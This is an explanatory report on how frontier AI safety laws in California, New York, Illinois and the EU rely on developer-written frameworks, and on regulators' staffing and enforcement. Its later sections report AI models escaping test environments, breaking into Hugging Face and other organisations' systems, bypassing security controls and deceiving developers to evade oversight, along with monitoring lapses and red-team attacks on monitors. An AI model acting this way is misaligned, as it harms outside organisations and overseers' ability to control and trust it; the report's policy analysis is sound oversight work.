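New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of California's text, including the revenue threshold and the definition of catastrophic risk, but is stricter in some respects. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, and the developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to US$1 million for a first violation and US$3 million for each later one.

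New York will also have a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services, and the developers will share the cost. The office can write further rules. The act suggests these rules might require developers to send the office their frameworks, but it does not mention a power to reject a framework.

Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The framework and audit requirements in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, SB 315) begin in January 2028. The deadlines for reporting incidents and the penalties are similar to New York's.

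Each year a large developer must hire an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but can restrict copying and note-taking. This is better than the arrangement for certifying Grenfell Tower's cladding, in which the manufacturer did not give the certifier its worst test results.

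However, the auditor checks whether the developer followed the act's procedures and its own framework, and does not have to judge whether its models are safe. A developer with a weak framework could pass every year. The developer also chooses the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient even though its fee is fixed. The developer only has to give the state a redacted copy of the report, which makes leniency harder to notice.

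### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It places the strictest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

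The act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains in detail how to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. A company that declines to sign, such as Meta, must show that it meets the duties by other adequate means.

A signatory to the Code writes its own framework and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. Before it puts a model on the European market, it must also send the office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, but it can release the model without waiting for the office to agree. Unless the new model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, the Code also calls for independent external evaluators, but the developer engages them itself.

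Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The Commission has much stronger enforcement powers than the American states. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or when the provider's documents are not enough to establish compliance. But it does not have to inspect every model, so checks will be routine only if the Commission chooses to make them so.

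| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
| Who writes the framework | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who approves it | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, but the AI Office receives it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | 2 to 15 days |
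| Who can inspect under the law | No agency | No agency | An auditor that the developer hires | The Commission, and evaluators that the developer engages |
| Who can seek or impose a penalty | Attorney General, through a court | Attorney General, through a court | Attorney General, through a court | The Commission |
| Maximum penalty | US$1 million per violation | US$1 million, then US$3 million | US$1 million, then US$3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

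### What is missing from Braithwaite's scheme

Under these laws, as in Braithwaite's 1982 scheme, a developer writes its own rules and the state can penalise it for breaking them. The American laws do this directly by making it a violation for a developer not to follow its framework. But they leave out the step where a regulator approves the rules or sends them back.

Without that stage, developers have a reason to write vague frameworks, because a precise promise is easier for the Attorney General to enforce than one open to interpretation. The first known allegation of a breach of SB 53 shows the problem. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. The model had reached the framework's "high" threshold for cybersecurity risk. The safeguards were meant to prevent behavior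 such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified in the model's safety report that it did not intend high cybersecurity risk alone to trigger the extra safeguards. OpenAI had thus written the rule and published its own interpretation of it along with the product it was supposed to restrain. A regulator with the power to approve the framework could have asked for clearer wording before any model depended on it. A court might now have to decide what the framework meant, as Australian courts had to decide what counted as assessing a borrower in ASIC's case against Westpac.

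Approving a framework would be of limited use without minimum standards to judge it against. Braithwaite wanted the legislature to set those standards. The state AI laws instead list subjects a framework must discuss and let each developer define its own danger thresholds. A developer could cover all ten subjects thoroughly and still accept a risk that most people would reject. The EU's Code is more demanding because a signatory has to justify the risk to the AI Office, but the signatory still decides what level of risk is acceptable.

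Current laws also largely lack routine verification. Braithwaite wanted internal compliance groups and government inspectors, but SB 53 relies instead on protections for whistleblowers and on the developer's own summaries. From 2028, the Illinois auditors will do some of the inspectors' job, including assessing each developer's internal controls, but they will work for the developer.

The American laws also lack most of the enforcement pyramid. They let an Attorney General seek a fine but not suspend a dangerous model. New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to operate without filing a statement of its ownership and contact details, but the specific penalty for not filing is US$1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The Commission has a much fuller range of powers, from requesting documents to removing a model from the market.

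### How large are the penalties?

SB 53's maximum penalty is small for any company the penalty applies to. For a developer that only just meets the revenue threshold of US$500 million, one maximum penalty is

1 / 500 = 0.002, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

For a developer with revenue of US$20 billion, it is

1 / 20,000 = 0.00005, or 0.005 percent.

That is half the proportion of premium income that the Australian insurer AAI paid for its infringement notices, and about 26 minutes of the developer's revenue. The EU's maximum of 3 percent would be US$600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. The EU's maximum stays the same share of revenue as a company grows, whereas the American penalties become a smaller share.

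A single episode could involve several violations, such as a false statement and a late incident report. But California would have to prove 600 violations, each deserving the maximum penalty, to reach the EU's figure for this developer. New York and Illinois, which have higher penalties for repeat violations, would each still need to prove 201.

Suppose that skipping a promised safety test lets a developer release a model a week early and earn an extra US$10 million in profit. If this counts as one violation, then by the deterrence rule California's penalty would not deter the developer even if punishment were certain. The EU's maximum would deter it if the chance of punishment were above

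10 / 600 ≈ 0.017, or about one in 60.

This calculation assumes that the Commission would impose the maximum fine, which it may rarely do. It also leaves out consequences that could matter more to a developer than the fine, such as lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws. Boeing, for example, lost far more from the grounding of the 737 MAX than from its criminal penalty.

Legislators considered much higher penalties. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model with a computing cost of US$1 billion, the maximum fines would have been US$100 million and US$300 million. Before the late amendments, SB 53 had a maximum fine of US$10 million. An earlier version of SB 53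 also required audits from 2030, which would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to another California State Assembly analysis.

New York then followed California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state cut its maximum penalties from US$10 million to US$1 million and from US$30 million to US$3 million. Developers face fewer conflicting demands when state laws match, but here matching also made California's low penalty the model for other states.

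### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined a developer under any of these laws, and no outcome of the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex appears to be public. The New York and Illinois penalties are not yet available, and the Commission has had its powers for only four months. The lack of fines is therefore weak evidence that regulators are choosing not to enforce the laws, particularly since ASIC took years to bring some of its cases.

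The most serious test began in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general wrote to the company. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) said OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. It also cited press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from several simultaneous evaluations.

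California opened a formal investigation and, at the end of September, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). By then OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models. Some of the models had bypassed security controls, and others had disrupted online services. The investigation shows that California can demand information from a developer even though SB 53 does not provide for inspections. But a subpoena served after an incident cannot prevent that incident, whereas a routine check might.

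In mid-November, California sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also alleges deceptive safety claims. States could sue for public nuisance and deception long before SB 53, which expressly leaves developers' other legal duties in place. A developer's legal exposure in California can therefore exceed SB 53's own penalties.

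SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The incident began during testing, and nobody has reported deaths or injuries from it. If it counts as a critical safety incident, that is probably because the models deceived OpenAI to escape its controls, and lawyers could argue over whether they did so "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If a reporting law leaves this in doubt, developers could fail to report some of the clearest warnings that they have lost control of a model.

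The EU has a similar problem. The Commission is examining incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked outside organisations, but *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, even though a model can evidently harm outsiders before then.

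The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been "very cooperative" before these requests.

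The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These questions are sensible first steps under responsive regulation, but they do not yet show whether the Commission will escalate if the answers are poor.

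The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those whose use can affect people's rights or safety, until December 2027, or until August 2028 where the system is part of a regulated product. It did not move the enforcement date for general-purpose models. But the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, has urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). He complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

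### Attempts to override state laws

The US federal government could also override the state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to National Law Review. In the order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

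An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and this one did not stop California from suing OpenAI eleven months later. But an act of Congress could override state laws, and under its own terms SB 53 will not apply where federal law pre-empts it. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald.

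The states have prepared differently for possible federal rules. California and New York may let developers satisfy their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois will accept a federal substitute for its act only if the substitute also requires equivalent independent audits. A weak federal reporting rule therefore could not replace the Illinois audits unless Congress or a court overrode the state's law. The White House and leading developers have agreed on a framework that includes independent auditing, but Duball describes it as nonbinding.

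### Australia's retreat from mandatory guardrails

Australia considered a stricter approach and then abandoned it. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings and for advanced general-purpose models, including risk management, testing, human oversight, record-keeping and assessments to show that developers had complied. At the same time, it published a similar set as a voluntary standard that companies could adopt before any law took effect.

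Australia has not enacted its proposed mandatory guardrails for AI. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, urged it to pause them until it had reviewed existing laws for gaps. In its National AI Plan, published in December 2025, the government chose to rely on existing laws and regulators instead. It also promised an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise those regulators, but no new regulator with power over frontier developers.

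Under this policy an AI developer has no specific legal duty to write a safety framework, and Australian authorities have to use general laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and computer crime. This may work for familiar harms, but it is less suited to a developer whose models are dangerous and have not yet hurt anyone. Duball also reports that an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website in 2026, so the risk is not remote.

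Hayne found that the banks had mostly broken existing laws. This gives some support to the Australian policy, because a new law would not have helped if ASIC had failed to enforce it too. But this reasoning applies only if existing law already forbids the dangerous conduct, and few general laws specify how much testing a frontier model needs before release.

### The case for disclosure first

Supporters of laws like SB 53 argue that governments should collect evidence before setting detailed rules. The act's opening findings say that a "robust and transparent evidence environment" can protect consumers while drawing on industry's expertise. Researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous capabilities, and a test written into law today might soon be useless. Braithwaite made the same objection to detailed rules, and it is stronger for a technology that changes every few months. California's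 Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the act's main definitions every year.

Disclosure can be useful even when no official has checked it. The Midas Project could make its allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had published a framework and a safety report that anyone could compare. Once developers publish their practices, legislators can also see which ones are common enough to require. Illinois passed its audit law within a year of SB 53, which suggests that starting with disclosure does not prevent stricter rules later.

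But comparing two documents can only reveal inconsistencies between them, not whether a developer ran a test badly, left out a worrying result or gave a false one. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith, but somebody has to discover the truth before the ban can be enforced. Civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers raise the same objection to the EU's rules in an open letter summarised by Uuk. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

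The history of chemical pollution suggests that disclosure is more informative when companies report the same measure. Factories reported their releases in pounds whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, so researchers could test whether the programme worked. SB 53's findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting", but the act lets each developer choose its own thresholds and assessments, so readers cannot easily compare one company's risk with another's. Illinois will at least require the summaries to be machine-readable, to help people verify claims about models.

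Much of the most useful evidence will also stay secret. Incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law, partly to protect security and trade secrets. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, which will let legislators learn how many incidents developers reported. But the Office will combine the information and remove developers' names, so customers and independent researchers will not be able to tell from the report which developer had which incidents.

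## Have AI developers kept their own safety commitments?

No regulator has to approve a developer's safety framework before a model goes on sale, so the effect of current AI laws depends largely on whether developers follow the frameworks they write. A developer breaks a commitment, and can be punished in court, when it acts against the text in force at the time. SB 53 allows developers to revise that text, and a court can't punish a lawful revision even if it removes as much protection as a breach would.

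### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 the White House persuaded fifteen AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous behaviour, share information about risks and protect unreleased models from theft. The White House created no mechanism for checking whether they kept these promises.

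In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments, using what each company had published by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point for an indicator only if its publications contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described.

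The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent (equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13 percent (equivalent to four). The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy of the model. They averaged 17 percent on this, and eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

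The scores mainly measure how much outsiders could confirm, which was very little for the security of model weights. A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its word. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft, and some signatories developed few models of their own. Earning a point is also weak evidence that the commitments worked, because a company might have done the same thing without them.

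The wording also made breaches hard to identify. For the first seven signatories, the commitments applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so they did not cover a new model that only matched the best of a company's rivals. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months.

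### What the frameworks promise

The safety frameworks developers have published since then are more detailed, but some promise much more than others. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared eight developers' frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice but did not grade them.

| Developer | Version compared | Who decides whether to go ahead | Audits |
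|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Chief executive and a designated safety officer, then the board and an oversight trust | Required for security at higher risk levels |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can reverse them | Independent security audits for high-capability models |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Internal councils approve the response to a warning | Mentioned only as an example |
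| Meta | July 2025 | A leadership team that the framework does not identify | None mentioned |
| xAI | August 2025 | Not clearly defined | None mentioned |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | No public framework found | | |

All five companies with a framework make the final decision themselves. xAI's framework also allowed for the possibility that the benefits of releasing a model would outweigh the risks identified by a test. Counting broken promises would make the companies that promised least look better than they should, because a promise that loose is hard to break and a developer without a framework has not made one.

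### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment in the policy's third version.

That October, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included this change in a list of nine criticisms of Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the exchange and summarises Amodei's defence of the change as a need for flexibility. Amodei also defended the company's broader strategy, a "race to the top" in which Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that responsible development is possible. He wrote that this strategy is "hugely more effective" if the company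 pursuing it is at the frontier. On this view, a company that stopped alone would lose most of its influence over the others.

Calvin listed the change alongside Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". The weakness in this reasoning is that it could also justify dropping any commitment that threatened Anthropic's lead. Those commitments matter most, because a developer doesn't need a promise to make it stop when it would lose nothing by stopping.

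Anthropic changed the text openly, which is in its favour. There appears to be no public evidence that the old policy already required the company to stop, so this was a revision and not a breach. Under Braithwaite's 1982 scheme, a regulator could have refused the revision.

Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker document, a "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei again cited the need for flexibility. As its name suggests, the framework is meant to satisfy legal duties. If SB 53's duty to follow a published framework covers only this one, Anthropic could depart from its fuller policy without breaking the law.

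Anthropic has since revised the policy again. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for two dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Listing the changes helps outsiders notice and question them. But a threshold restrains a company less if it can move the threshold as its models get closer.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to classify, because the company may have broken an ambiguous rule of its own or only interpreted it in its favour.

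### Safeguards that were not running

A company can also fail to carry out a policy without anyone deciding to abandon it. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors until April 2026. Contractors are easier to identify than anonymous customers, which probably reduced the danger. But the gap lasted about eleven months, and the public learned of it only because Anthropic disclosed it in its August risk report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reports that the company also disclosed a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

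Such lapses may be common wherever safety work lacks support. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do this work in companies and found that staff often still lacked the training and organisational support to do it well. The studies covered many kinds of AI, so they are only indirect evidence about frontier developers.

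A company can miss its own failures even when it is looking for them. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, staff discovered that the search had missed some tests with internet access. The transcripts of those tests contained a fourth incident, from January.

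Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts selected 9.2 million, about 2 percent, for Claude to review. The search found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. Anthropic found the fourth incident because it was preparing to show its records to outside reviewers. This is some evidence that outside review can improve a company's own checks even before the reviewers find anything.

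Most of these examples concern Anthropic, partly because it publishes so much about its own failures. The lack of similar reports about xAI or DeepSeek does not show that they have had fewer lapses.

### Safety measures that cost money

In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost. These included supporting SB 53 when AI regulation was politically unpopular, using strong safeguards against biological weapons, delaying the release of its Mythos model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

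OpenAI has made some sacrifices too. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both companies reported slowing reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, after a series of incidents in which models acted against their developers' intentions.

Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

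In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published in December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the effect of the training delay. Their median estimate was that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length. The effect is probably small in part because smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic and other developers have not stopped. The estimate does not include the benefit of any security improvements Anthropic makes during that time, and those improvements may be the better reason for the delay.

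These measures show that a developer will sometimes give something up for safety, but few show a developer keeping a promise it would have preferred to break. Anthropic's commitment to pause had stopped applying nine months before the training delay, so nothing in its framework appears to have required the delay or to prevent the company from ending it early.

### METR's review of the August risk report

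In a risk report, a developer argues that its models are safe enough to use. In its August report, which covers models up to 15 July, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) as low, up from very low in February.

The argument consists of eight claims. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they hide from testers. It then argues that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour would be very unlikely to go unnoticed, and that misalignment limited to particular situations would do little expected harm. Other claims concern safeguards, such as monitoring the models that staff use inside the company. Anthropic considered these safeguards likely to prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model were misaligned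 across its behaviour and nobody knew.

METR published its assessment of this argument in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR worked only from the internal version of the report and describes its review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments but did not change any conclusions.

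METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That makes the conclusion less reassuring, because each new model is likely to be more capable, which would weaken the main reason for confidence.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high. If the company's methods would indicate low risk 95 percent of the time when the risk is low, but also 80 percent of the time when it is high, then after a finding of low risk the chance that it is actually high is

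(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17, or 17 percent.

The finding would have lowered the chance by only three percentage points. If the methods missed a high risk only 10 percent of the time, the same finding would lower the chance to about 3 percent.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore have been too confident in one of the main safeguards. METR could warn readers about this, but readers could not examine the examples and decide for themselves.

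In May, METR had reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about automated research. As in its later review, METR accepted Anthropic's rating of the risk, here "very low", but did not think the report adequately supported it. METR (2026) based its agreement on other evidence.

### Access that depends on consent

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to employees' so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Anthropic began doing so within about a month. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

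METR's next assessment, in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could still redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company's stated reason was to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This concern is reasonable, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could increase the danger. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it more important for other experts to see it.

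The public version of Anthropic's August report had also sounded more certain than the private one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two but considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

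METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. If they did, Anthropic failed to recognise it. Outsiders cannot determine whether they did without the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and that its staff are too few and too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot lawfully send its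 supervisors away. METR therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, as a certifier does when it needs a manufacturer's business, although METR needs access rather than fees.

METR's record suggests this has not made it timid. Besides criticizing the risk reports, it spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and reported several new vulnerabilities. In October it published similar results for OpenAI, from an exercise with a researcher from Redwood Research, according to METR's *Updates*.

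The more serious problem is that developers can refuse to be assessed, or take part and then refuse to fix what the evaluators find. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but participation was voluntary, and a company with alarming evidence has the most reason to stay out.

Even with guaranteed access, evaluators would still find it hard to decide what to verify. Cotra argues that developers do not yet make structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An evaluator working inside Anthropic can check whether a monitoring system was switched on, but may not be able to tell whether it would catch a model trying to avoid it.

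## Are AI regulators open to the same forbearance and capture?

A regulator can show forbearance only if it has powers it can choose not to use. Among the main public bodies that deal with frontier developers, the EU's AI Office and the American state attorneys general can seek or impose penalties, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) cannot. (In 2026 the US government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) Both test models and advise their governments, so capture would affect what they test and publish.

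### Staff and money

The table combines figures from Agence Europe, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) and UK AISI's description of itself. A question mark means no separate figure for AI appears to be public.

| | Power to punish | Staff | Funding | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, through the Commission | About 140 in 2026, of whom 40 work on AI safety | €46.5 million initially | By agreement until August 2026; the Commission can now demand it |
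| CAISI | No | Small teams, not hiring in September 2026 | US$10 million a year | By voluntary agreement |
| UK AISI | No | About 250 in August 2025; now over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | By cooperation with developers |
| State attorneys general | Yes, through a court | ? | ? | No routine access; subpoena during an investigation |

In July 2026, the AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Divided among five large developers, that would be about seven people each, as many as the FSA had on RBS before it cut the team. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the AI Office's two enforcement units had a total of 71 people in August and expected about 40 more posts in 2027.

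CAISI has less money. Its US$10 million is about 0.5 percent of the US$1.85 billion that Congress gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to a letter from members of the US House (2026). The think tank IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at US$15 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, thinks it needs close to US$100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

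State attorneys general are in a different position because they mostly act after something has gone wrong. California could sue OpenAI without having a laboratory to test models, because the company had already confirmed the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Access and information

Before August 2026, the AI Office had to rely on developers' voluntary cooperation. In March, an official said larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including in a summary of training data that the law already required (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The office then struggled to get access to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments in April. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a similar model. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, led the talks for the company, according to LaCasse.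 By 1 June, the Commission had reached an agreement with Anthropic too, PPC Land reports.

Competition between the two companies may have helped the Commission here. But a regulator that relies on companies to offer access has a reason not to upset them. The AI Act has since weakened this influence by letting the Commission demand access, including to source code.

The Commission still prefers to talk first. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. This is close to ASIC's old habit of asking how it could resolve a matter by agreement. Responsive regulation also recommends starting with dialogue, provided that the Commission escalates when a developer resists.

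The AI Act also contains something like an enforceable undertaking. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that a provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that it need take no further action. The paper compares this with EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the law. Hayne objected to ASIC's undertakings because they also allowed companies to settle without such a finding.

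The early signs are better than in Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their summer incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By early December the Commission was assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). That would be about five months after OpenAI confirmed the break-in. ASIC took years to sue anyone over fees for no service, although a lawsuit is a later step than opening a formal investigation.

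CAISI and UK AISI still depend on developers' consent. In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated earlier ones to reflect the administration's directives (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). In August, leading developers agreed to a White House framework under which they can submit a model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the government does not plan to publish the framework. A source told Nolan that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", terms that help determine which models it covers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer has followed it.

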